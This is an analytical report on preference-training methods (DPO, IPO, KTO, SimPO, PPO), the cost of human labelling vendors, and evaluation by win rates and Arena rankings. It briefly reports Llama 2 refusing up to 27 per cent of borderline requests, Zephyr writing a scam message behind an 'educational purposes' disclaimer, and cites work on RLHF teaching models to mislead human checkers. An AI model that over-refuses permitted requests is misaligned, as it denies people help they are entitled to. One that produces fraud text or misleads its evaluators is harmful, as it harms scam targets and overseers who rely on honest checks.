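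A training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 chips, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning for a model of nearly the same size had taken 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours. Their chips were older, so this more than hundredfold difference exaggerates how much compute the method itself saved, but it did save a small team time.

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks two-turn conversations out of ten. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times the size and had been trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. Zephyr was slightly behind Llama 2 Chat on AlpacaEval, another test judged by GPT-4, and much worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at mathematics and coding.

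Tunstall and colleagues also tested how much DPO had contributed. One pass of imitation alone scored 6.64, already close to Llama 2 Chat, so much of Zephyr's success came from Mistral's base model and GPT-3.5's dialogues. Adding a pass of DPO raised the score to 7.00. Training the model to imitate the top-rated answers instead lowered the score from 6.64 to 6.19, which is good evidence that the comparisons taught the model something that copying good answers did not. DPO without imitation first scored only 4.76.

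The researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers and models trained on its output, which was the main weakness. They also ignored safety. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one and added that it was for educational purposes.

### What IPO, KTO and SimPO change

Most preference data records one choice per pair, which the DPO formula treats as if the judge would prefer the same answer every time. No finite gap in reward can match that, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and the model can drift towards giving one fixed answer. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes part of the problem to DPO's lack of a reward model, which acts as a restraint in RLHF.

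Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the open-ended reward with the share of comparisons an answer would win, which can't exceed one. As *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains, a bounded quantity cannot swamp the KL penalty as DPO's implied reward can. The resulting loss is simple:

IPO loss = (change in preferred log-probability − change in rejected log-probability − 1/(2τ))²

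With τ at 0.1, the target for the difference is 5. In the example above the difference is 4, so the loss has fallen from 25 to 1. It reaches zero at 5 and rises again beyond that. The two methods' values of τ are not interchangeable, because IPO's trades divergence against wins instead of reward. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far either one has moved from its starting probability.

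It is less clear how much this overfitting hurts in practice. After one pass of DPO, Zephyr ranked almost all its training pairs correctly, a common sign of memorising, but two more passes improved its MT-Bench score.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) replaces pairs of answers with a good-or-bad label for each single answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method's loss on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The researchers split each pair into one good and one bad example, and KTO matched or beat DPO with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also kept up with DPO after they removed up to 90 per cent of the good examples. A thumbs-up button collects this kind of label, so KTO suits a company with many users better than a university.

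In the same paper, a simplified, offline version of PPO, which gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, none of the preference methods improved much on imitation alone, although Ethayarajh and colleagues thought stronger base models might gain more.

SimPO addresses a mismatch in DPO. DPO scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability, but only the current probability matters when the model generates text. If training in the example had raised the preferred answer only from −12 to −11.5 and left the rejected one at −11, DPO would score the preferred answer higher, but the model would still be likelier to write the rejected one. SimPO's reward is the answer's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*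 (2025) sets out the formula, which also requires the preferred answer to score higher by a fixed margin.

Averaging over tokens keeps an answer's length from distorting its score. SimPO also needs no frozen copy of the starting model, which saves memory, though *SimPO* (2024) notes that DPO could save as much if programmers computed the copy's probabilities separately. Without the copy, however, the loss no longer keeps the model near its starting point.

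### DPO against a better PPO

DPO models led the early academic tests, even though the best-known commercial assistants were trained with PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that academic groups had been running PPO badly. On a set of introductory programming problems, ordinary PPO with small batches lowered a model's success rate from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Three changes to PPO, most importantly much larger batches, brought the rate to 44.4 per cent. Larger batches need more hardware, so DPO's early advantage was partly that it worked for people who couldn't afford to run PPO well.

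Once Xu and colleagues had repaired PPO, it beat DPO on every task they tested. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest tied. On a set of harder programming contest problems, imitation alone solved 15.2 per cent and PPO solved 22.4 per cent. DPO solved none, because the model had begun to write meaningless code.

Xu and colleagues explain DPO's failures with a small example. A model gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3. The data contain one pair, in which a judge preferred answer 1 to answer 2. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the model never gives answer 2, so a model that gives answer 3 nine times in ten and answer 1 otherwise has the same loss as one that always gives answer 1. Under the RLHF objective, the model would still never give answer 3. Real training starts from the old model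 and would rarely produce so extreme a result, but in a simulation with eight possible answers, DPO raised the probability of one that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23.

PPO has some protection against this, because it trains on answers that the model has just written. If the model starts writing strange text, that text gets a score and a KL penalty. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, and gets no signal about anything outside them.

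The remedy is to collect pairs from the model itself. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on a public safety dataset and measured the share of its answers that were safe. DPO reached 55.4 per cent, or 71.8 per cent if the model first learned to imitate safe answers from the same dataset. The researchers then had the model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and repeated DPO for four rounds. This raised the share to 99.9 per cent, level with PPO, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. On the programming contests, repeated DPO solved only 3.2 per cent of the problems, even though automatic tests had labelled the model's programs almost perfectly.

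Lambert treats fresh data from the model being trained, or a closely related model, as a general requirement for good preference training, but admits that the evidence for this is thinly documented. Collecting that data cancels part of what DPO saved, because in each round the model has to generate new answers, which then need either a reward model or a new batch of labels.

A second comparison suggests the gap is smaller. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across 11 benchmarks. Its largest gain was on coding (2.9 points), but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

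The choice of data mattered far more. When the model was trained with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before any preference training. The worst result came from training on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), which lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best came from the GPT-4-rated dataset that Zephyr had used, which outperformed a set of human judgements more than twice its size.

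### What DPO costs now, and who uses it

The Allen Institute for AI published a complete modern training recipe, including its costs, in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The institute released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest reasoning model was trained with imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it improved at each stage. For the version that gives short, direct answers, the team added preference pairs that favour brevity.

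The whole process took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took 47 days and post-training about nine. DPO took less time per run than imitation training, for which the team ran four parallel jobs for 36 hours on 256 chips each. A full DPO sweep of learning rates (the size of each training step) took about 18 hours with 64 chips per job, though cluster crashes stretched it to several days. At the same price, 64 chips for 18 hours cost about $2,300. Reinforcement learning ran for about five days, and the team later extended it by 21 days on 224 chips, which would cost about $226,000. These figures exclude salaries and the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe.

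Smaller projects show a similar pattern. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), a study of how well models compare texts, a DPO run took about 33 hours on one H100. Reinforcement learning took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or roughly five to ten times the computing. In *More Than Just Style* (2026), a study of personality in language models, all the training, including failed attempts, took about 98 GPU-hours. Evaluation took 294, about three times as many.

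A single DPO run is cheap, but getting a good result can take several runs because DPO is sensitive to its settings. Rafailov and colleagues reported good results with almost no tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, systematically tested different settings on five sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best combination of learning rate and τ would beat the worst in about 84.5 per cent of comparisons. The worst settings left the model worse than it was before DPO training, and settings that worked well for one model size or dataset often failed on another.

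The researchers also could not rely on DPO's own loss to find good settings, because the run with the lowest loss on held-back pairs performed about halfway between the best and the worst. LLM judges were a better guide. For all but the smallest model, two judges from different companies ranked the settings in nearly the same order, and runs stopped after 20 to 30 per cent of training already gave useful rankings. The full study used about 11,849 GPU-hours, or around $24,000 at the Olmo team's price. That is a lot for a university department, but well below $100,000, Lambert's lowest figure for a human data budget.

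Mahadik and colleagues describe DPO as widely used in post-training, and open projects support this. Most companies publish too little about their leading commercial models to tell whether they used it. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's training and DeepSeek's recipe for R1 both describe reinforcement learning, but neither rules out DPO somewhere in the process. In the open recipes of 2025, DPO had become a cheap middle stage, followed by a longer stage of reinforcement learning.

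### Who paid for the cheap research

The Stanford team had no industrial budget. Its paper's acknowledgements list a Stanford seed grant, the US Office of Naval Research, a graduate fellowship and a university centre that supplied part of the computing. Yet within a few months the team had changed how open developers train models, because its idea was quick to test. The researchers could train a small model, have GPT-4 compare the answers and find out whether the method worked without hiring a labelling workforce. This suggests that easy checking did much more than the inventors' own funding to set the pace of progress.

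But other people had already paid for most of what the DPO team used. OpenAI had bought the thousands of hours of labelling behind the Reddit comparisons, and had built GPT-2 and the GPT-4 judge. Anthropic had collected the dialogues. The other models, GPT-J and Pythia, came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Zephyr depended even more on companies. Its base model came from Mistral AI, and its dialogues and ratings came from OpenAI's models. Mahadik and colleagues trained Alibaba's models and judged them with another Alibaba model and one from Google.

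The support also suited this kind of research unusually well. Open base models help anyone who studies language models, including interpretability researchers, but ready-made human comparisons and a judge that could mark answers in bulk helped preference training in particular. The judge made checking cheap, and it existed because OpenAI had spent heavily on a product it could sell, so the DPO case doesn't cleanly separate the effect of checkability from the effects of money and commercial demand. It does show that the group making an advance need not be the group paying for its inputs, and that once a company has released a dataset, many teams can download and use it at little cost.

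Companies don't share everything that small teams need. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model came with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. A small team can implement DPO in an afternoon and buy ratings from a commercial model, though those ratings will reflect that model's preferences. But it can't easily get better data than everyone else has, which Ivison and colleagues' results suggest matters most.

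## How much money has gone into human judgements, and what did it buy?

Laboratories usually buy human comparisons from data vendors, companies that recruit and manage the people who judge. Lambert compares finding a vendor to getting scarce NVIDIA chips. When demand is high, vendors have too few workers to meet it, so they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business.

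### How a contract runs

The buyer and vendor first agree on instructions, a long document that sets priorities and works through difficult cases. The buyer also has to book the workers, possibly weeks ahead for people who can judge mathematics or code, because they are in high demand. The vendor can't always move the dates if the buyer's model is late.

The vendor then delivers comparisons in weekly batches. In Lambert's example, a small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. In the first weeks, the two sides correct misunderstandings, and the buyer throws away a larger share of the data than it does later. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see the comparisons improve its model.

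Because preference training works best on the model's own recent answers, the buyer has to train on each batch of comparisons quickly, so that the next batch uses answers from the improved model. A team without a working training pipeline pays people to judge answers from a model it already distrusts. Lambert thinks laboratories have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons they never used to train a final model.

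According to Lambert, some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data by default, which helps explain why open developers have so little of it.

### Meta's purchase for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its models of that name, gives the fullest public account of a large purchase of human judgements. Meta's contractors wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. They made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released.

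Meta spent less on demonstrations. It stopped collecting them at 27,540, after its researchers checked 180 examples and found that the model's own answers were often as good as those contractors had written. They moved the effort to comparisons.

Meta did not publish what it paid for the comparisons, so Lambert estimated the price in his newsletter, Interconnects, assuming roughly market rates. His first post, *Llama 2*, put it at $20 million to $25 million. Within days, his *Llama 2 follow-up* cut the estimate to about $8 million, because he had confused prompts with turns of conversation, and each prompt in the data had about four turns. Lambert expected the whole project to have cost $20 million to $45 million, so at $8 million the comparisons would have been between a sixth and two-fifths of the total.

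*The Economics of Alignment*, a post on a personal blog, estimates that a human comparison costs 30 to 67 cents, far less than the roughly $5.60 implied by Lambert's figure. At the blog's prices, Meta's purchase would have cost less than $1 million.

Wages suggest that the higher price is closer to the truth. Dzieza and Field (2025) reported in *Feeding the machine*, a feature for The Verge, that the vendor Surge AI paid its workers around $30 an hour. At that rate, the lower price of 67 cents covers 80 seconds of work. Meta's answers averaged 234 tokens, so reading two of them would take about a minute and a half, before the contractor had written a prompt or thought about the choice. The lower price would be more plausible if workers elsewhere earned less. On either estimate, a comparison cost far more than in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, where the labour for each one cost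 less than a cent.

### The companies that sell judgements

Scale AI labelled images for self-driving cars before it supplied comparisons for language models. It was the best-known vendor in 2024, but Surge AI was larger. Vinn and Hu (2025), in *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, reported that Scale had revenue of $870 million that year and Surge more than $1 billion. Surge had grown without outside investors and was looking for some at a valuation of over $15 billion. Google, Scale's largest customer, spent $150 million with Scale in 2024 and had set aside $200 million for 2025, according to Verdict, which cites Reuters.

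In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence". O'Brien (2025) put the price at $14.3 billion. The stake carried no voting rights, and the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). That was more than 33 times Scale's 2024 revenue.

Google and OpenAI then planned to leave Scale, because a vendor sees what its customers are trying to improve and Scale might reveal this to Meta. OpenAI had other reasons too, and told Fortune (2025) that it had already been winding down its work with Scale and looking for suppliers of more specialised data. Some customers later came back, but Scale has since turned towards businesses and governments. It named a former Google Cloud executive as chief executive in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google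 Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*). In December it cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI laboratories (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

Mercor gained from Scale's troubles. It started in 2023 as a recruitment agency and moved into training data after Scale asked it for 1,200 software engineers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million that September. Financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* give firmer numbers. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent came from developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

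The $614 million is gross revenue, meaning everything customers paid. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the same report. Gross revenue therefore exaggerates Mercor's size as a business, but it is the right figure for what laboratories spend on human work.

Investors have bet on further growth. Mercor said its annual recurring revenue had reached $2 billion by July (Lazarus, 2026, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*). In November its chief executive announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Snorkel AI, a smaller rival, had raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel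 AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

These valuations depend on a few buyers. Scale fell about 15 per cent short of its $1 billion revenue goal for 2024, The Information reported, but investors still prepared to value it at around $25 billion. Appen, an Australian vendor from an earlier wave of machine learning, earned 80 per cent of its revenue from five technology companies. Dzieza and Field found that its market value had fallen by 97 per cent from about $4.3 billion in 2020. Vendors' income follows what a handful of laboratories want at the time, so commercial demand for AI products determines spending more than any long-term research plan does.

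### What the totals mix together

Dzieza and Field put spending on human training data at over $10 billion in 2025, the vast majority of it by about five companies. They based the figure on rough estimates from investors and people in the industry, and noted that no good statistics exist. The total covers several products, not just preference pairs.

A preference rating takes a person minutes. Demonstrations take longer, because someone has to write a good answer or work through a task. Rubrics can take longer still. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that a single rubric might contain over a dozen criteria, and that spending ten hours or more refining it was not unusual. Environments are simplified copies of software, such as a sales database or a food-delivery app, in which a model practises a task and a program or rubric marks the result. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated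 hundreds of business applications for this purpose.

A large order of rubrics costs far more than a large order of ratings. People in the industry told Dzieza and Field that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. If each took ten hours at Surge's $30 an hour, 100,000 rubrics would cost $30 million in pay alone, nearly four times Lambert's estimate for all of Meta's comparisons. Specialists such as lawyers charge more. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, said laboratories were still buying the older kinds of data too, but the vendors' published revenue does not show how much. Spending on preference pairs was therefore at most the $10 billion, and probably much less.

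Vendors' revenue also reached billions of dollars only after InstructGPT, DPO and Llama 2, when many laboratories were moving to rubrics and environments. Spending on that scale therefore cannot explain how the methods were developed, although it may explain how commercial assistants became so polished.

No comparable total exists for the rest of alignment research, because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on interpretability or on ways of supervising more capable systems. For a sense of proportion, the $150 million Google paid Scale in 2024 would have employed 300 researchers for a year at $500,000 each.

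### Did human data cost more than computing?

Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train that year's leading models. They added up the estimated revenues of companies such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox for labelling, and public estimates for models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B for computing.

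The ratio compares everything the labelling vendors sold with the computing cost of each model's final training run. As Zhu and Kang acknowledge, the computing figure leaves out the data centres, experiments and research that came before that run. The labelling figure counts all the vendors' sales, whether or not the data went into one of those models. Google was Scale's largest customer, but Zhu and Kang do not name any Google model on the computing side, and Scale also sold to governments and to businesses outside AI. These mismatches inflate the ratio, while leaving out people whom laboratories employ directly to label data lowers it. The estimate supports the modest claim that human data is a major cost of training, but the true ratio could easily be well below 3.1.

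Zhu and Kang's growth figure is weaker. They report that labelling costs rose by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs rose by a factor of 1.3. Scale and Surge alone took in about $1.9 billion in 2024, so if the whole market had grown 88-fold, it would have been worth only about $21 million in 2023. That isn't believable, because Scale already managed a very large workforce then. The figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which one start-up can dominate. Zhu and Kang attribute it largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue went from $1 million to $100 million in record time, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

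The estimate also has little to do with preference pairs, because Zhu and Kang were mainly interested in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One of their two case studies is SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 expert examples, which they priced at $100 each, or $60,000 in all. The other, MiniMax-M1, used $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples, which would cost $14 million at the same price. The $100 is a guess, but Zhu and Kang point out that the human data would still cost more than the computing in both cases if the true price were a tenth of that. Meta's contractors, however, judged pairs of answers for a small fraction of $100, so these ratios of data cost to computing cost do not carry over to RLHF.

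### What more comparisons bought

Meta's researchers measured the benefit of more data by training reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of it as the weekly batches arrived. They checked how often each model predicted the contractors' choices. Accuracy generally rose with more data and with larger models, and it was still rising when the purchase ended. The researchers expected any gain in the reward model to improve the chat model, other things being equal.

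A reward model's accuracy can keep rising with more data even as returns diminish sharply. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points. Meta bought about 22 times as many comparisons as that team used, or nearly four and a half doublings. If the same rate held for conversation, the extra data would add about five points, and another doubling, for one more point or so, would cost Meta another $8 million at Lambert's price.

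Later comparisons also taught less because the answers had become more alike. As Llama 2's chat model improved, the contractors saw smaller differences between the two answers, and a growing share of their choices were close to ties. Meta's helpfulness reward model did well on clear choices and little better than a coin toss on the closest ones:

| How the contractor rated the preferred answer | Reward model made the same choice |
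|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% |

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model as the data came in. From the third version on, its own reward models scored the answers above ChatGPT's for both helpfulness and safety. Because those reward models may have favoured the model they had helped train, the researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge. This gave Llama 2 a smaller lead, but its win rate was still above 60 per cent. Human raters compared the largest Llama 2 model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, which included no coding or reasoning. They preferred Llama 2 36 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 32.5 per cent, and rated the other 31.5 per cent as ties. Meta had still roughly matched the leading chat product in everyday conversation, using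 comparisons that probably cost less than $10 million on top of an expensive base model.

The comparisons were not the only reason for the improvement. Meta also changed its training method between versions, adding PPO only at the end. The third version became worse at writing rhyming poems, and the researchers fixed this without new judgements by also training on the best answers from earlier versions. More optimisation did not always help. Lambert reported that Llama 2 refused up to 27 per cent of borderline requests, and suspected the cause was too many training steps against a reward model that was often wrong. *Llama 2* remains unusually informative about this process. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their training data, found nothing in Meta's follow-up work about how the company used its preference data.

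Language models can label answers cheaply, which limits the value of human labels. *The Economics of Alignment* puts AI feedback at about an eleventh of the price of human feedback. On Meta's own helpfulness test, GPT-4 agreed with the contractors 58.6 per cent of the time, although the researchers gave it no training and only asked it to choose the better answer. Meta's reward model, trained on more than a million human comparisons, reached 63.2 per cent, a lead of less than five points. Its lead was larger on safety, where it scored 64.5 per cent to GPT-4's 58.1. Part of each lead must come from the guidelines that Meta wrote for its contractors, which GPT-4 never saw.

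Ivison and colleagues' comparison of datasets and Zephyr's result against Llama 2's chat model both showed no advantage for human labels over GPT-4's in the finished models, although Zephyr lacked the safety training that was a large part of what Meta had paid for. In late 2023, an open developer could therefore use another company's model as the judge and get most of the general helpfulness that a multimillion-dollar purchase of human judgements would bring. Human judges were worth the extra money mainly when a developer wanted to enforce its own rules or needed judgements that the available models could not make.

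## How cheaply can a new model be judged, and what do win rates miss?

Meta bought more than 1.4 million comparisons to train Llama 2 but used only about 4,000 prompts to compare the finished model with ChatGPT. A few hundred comparisons are often enough to find out which of two models judges prefer, but teaching a model how to behave across everything people might ask takes many more.

### How many comparisons a test needs

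Suppose judges compare two models on n prompts, picked at random from the requests that matter to the developer. By chance, the new model's share of wins, p, will differ a little from its true win rate. In 95 per cent of such tests, the difference will be no more than about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

When the models are close, p is near 0.5, and 384 comparisons give a margin of 5 percentage points. A margin of 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and a margin of 1 point about 9,600. Lopsided results need fewer. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and at that rate 196 comparisons would give a margin of 5 points, while 50 would be plenty to show which model people preferred. Two late versions of the same model may differ by only a point or two, and telling them apart takes thousands of comparisons.

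The margin of error accounts only for chance. It is calculated as if the comparisons were independent, but four judges marking the same 96 prompts give less information than 384 different prompts would. It also doesn't account for prompts that differ from real use or for habits the judges share, such as favouring long answers, and more comparisons don't correct either error.

### What the judging costs

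LLM judges are priced by the token. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick cost a median of $0.24 per million tokens read and $0.77 per million written, up to ten times less than OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A judge might read 1,000 tokens (its instructions, the prompt and two answers) and write 200 tokens of reasoning, which would cost about 0.04 cents at Maverick's prices.

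Prices for human checking vary more, and the table below compares the two estimates from the previous section with a third. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people $1.50 to $3 to check a single answer for up to three minutes.

| Judge | One judgement | 384 judgements | 2,400 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge at Maverick's prices | $0.0004 | $0.15 | $0.95 |
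| LLM judge at ten times those prices | $0.004 | $1.50 | $9.50 |
| Person, estimate in *The Economics of Alignment* | $0.30–$0.67 | $115–$257 | $720–$1,608 |
| Person, three-minute check by Wen and colleagues | $1.50–$3 | $576–$1,152 | $3,600–$7,200 |
| Person, from Lambert's estimate for Llama 2 | $5.60 | $2,150 | $13,440 |

Even the most expensive entry costs far less than a modest $500,000 contract for training data. The cheapest entries cost less than the training run being judged, since a run like Zephyr's would cost roughly $64 to $128 at $2 per chip-hour.

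Judging is also quick. If a person needs a minute and a half to read two answers, ten people can make 384 comparisons in an hour and 2,400 in six hours. An LLM judge can compare many pairs at once and finish in minutes.

An A/B test takes longer because it measures what users do with a product over time. Each user sees only one version, so chance affects the results of both groups, and a company needs about 768 users in each to measure the difference between two rates near 50 per cent to within 5 points. A large company can find that many almost at once, but to learn whether people come back the following week, it still has to wait a week. It also has to give some users a model that may be worse. Developers therefore have good reason to test dozens of versions with judges and run A/B tests, like those OpenAI ran on GPT-4o, only on the few that do well.

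### From win rates to ratings

Comparing 200 models two at a time would take 19,900 separate tests. Developers avoid this by giving each model a rating, usually on the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The gap between two ratings follows from the win rate:

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p))

| Win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| 52% | 14 |
| 55% | 35 |
| 60% | 70 |
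| 64% | 100 |
| 76% | 200 |
| 85% | 301 |

The Elo formula is the reward model's Bradley-Terry formula in other units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. A 35-point Elo lead corresponds to a 55 per cent win rate. Judges still prefer the lower-rated model's answer 45 times in 100, so one user would find the difference hard to notice, even though it looks decisive in a ranking. With 384 comparisons against an equally strong opponent, a rating is uncertain by about 35 points either way, and with 2,400 by about 14.

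### Arena

The best-known ratings come from Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them or declares a tie. Arena first used Elo's system and later changed to the Bradley-Terry formula. A model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one, and two models can be ranked even if they have never been compared directly.

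*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions this method needs: the votes on each model must be an unbiased sample of its performance, preferences must not be circular, and a chain of comparisons must connect every model to every other.

Visitors to Arena vote on models for free while trying them out, supplying judgments that laboratories otherwise pay for. Arena reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. At 30 cents each, those votes would have cost about $25 million.

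LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025, a month after it incorporated, and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October 2026 it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The Next Web (2026) called LMArena's leaderboard "the de facto scorecard for frontier AI models".

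The company sells evaluations to AI laboratories and other businesses. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the developers that use these evaluations to refine their models, and Arena ranks the models of all three. A laboratory can therefore buy evaluations that help it please the kind of voter who will later rank its model. Arena has also begun to measure things that votes do not capture well, including factual accuracy and performance on long tasks. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which is meant to show how models depart from human values in real use.

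### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million Arena comparisons among 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Arena published scores only for models that a developer made public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

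Picking the highest-rated of several versions can raise a model's rating even if none of the versions is any better. Suppose a developer submits 50 equally good models and each gets 3,000 votes. Chance typically moves each rating about 6 points above or below its true value, and the luckiest of the 50 will on average be rated about 14 points too high. In its reply, Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points for the same numbers of models and votes. It added that the advantage disappears as new votes on the released model come in.

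Singh and colleagues believed the effect was much larger, but their evidence for its size is weak. They simulated a developer choosing among versions of differing quality, and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much they assumed the versions would differ in quality.

They also tested Arena itself by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer that can publish whichever score is higher still benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 55.5 per cent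 for the higher-scoring version.

The companies and their critics disagree most about this second kind of gain, which comes from real differences between the versions. Arena considers it a benefit because developers learn which of their models is best. That is true if voters' choices are a good guide to quality. But if voters favor a feature that does not help them, testing 27 versions is an efficient way to find the model that exploits that preference.

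Access to Arena's data matters for the same reason. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent. They then trained models on mixtures of the same total size. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from Arena's users, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but performance on other tasks improved little. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters, so the result does not show how far a model would climb in the public ranking. It does suggest that developers can raise a model's score on this kind of test without making the model better overall.

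Arena promised to state openly that every developer may test several versions before release. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

### Length, layout and Llama 4 Maverick

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a reward model learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A language model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

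The most public case involved Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's announcement gave an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" (reported in Willison, 2025), but the version developers could download was different. When users complained that it performed worse than the ranking suggested, Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

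Three rankings show how much the change of version mattered:

| Model and method | Rank on Arena |
|---|---|
| Experimental Maverick, ordinary votes | 2nd |
| Experimental Maverick, with style control | 5th |
| Standard Maverick | 32nd |

Arena's style control adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, with the aim of measuring content alone. It moved the experimental model down only three places, so the adjustment accounted for little of the gap in rank between that model and the standard version. Some of the rest may come from qualities that are harder to count, such as an eager tone, and some from better answers. The Decoder also warned that many models' scores were close together, so a drop of 30 places can overstate a difference in quality.

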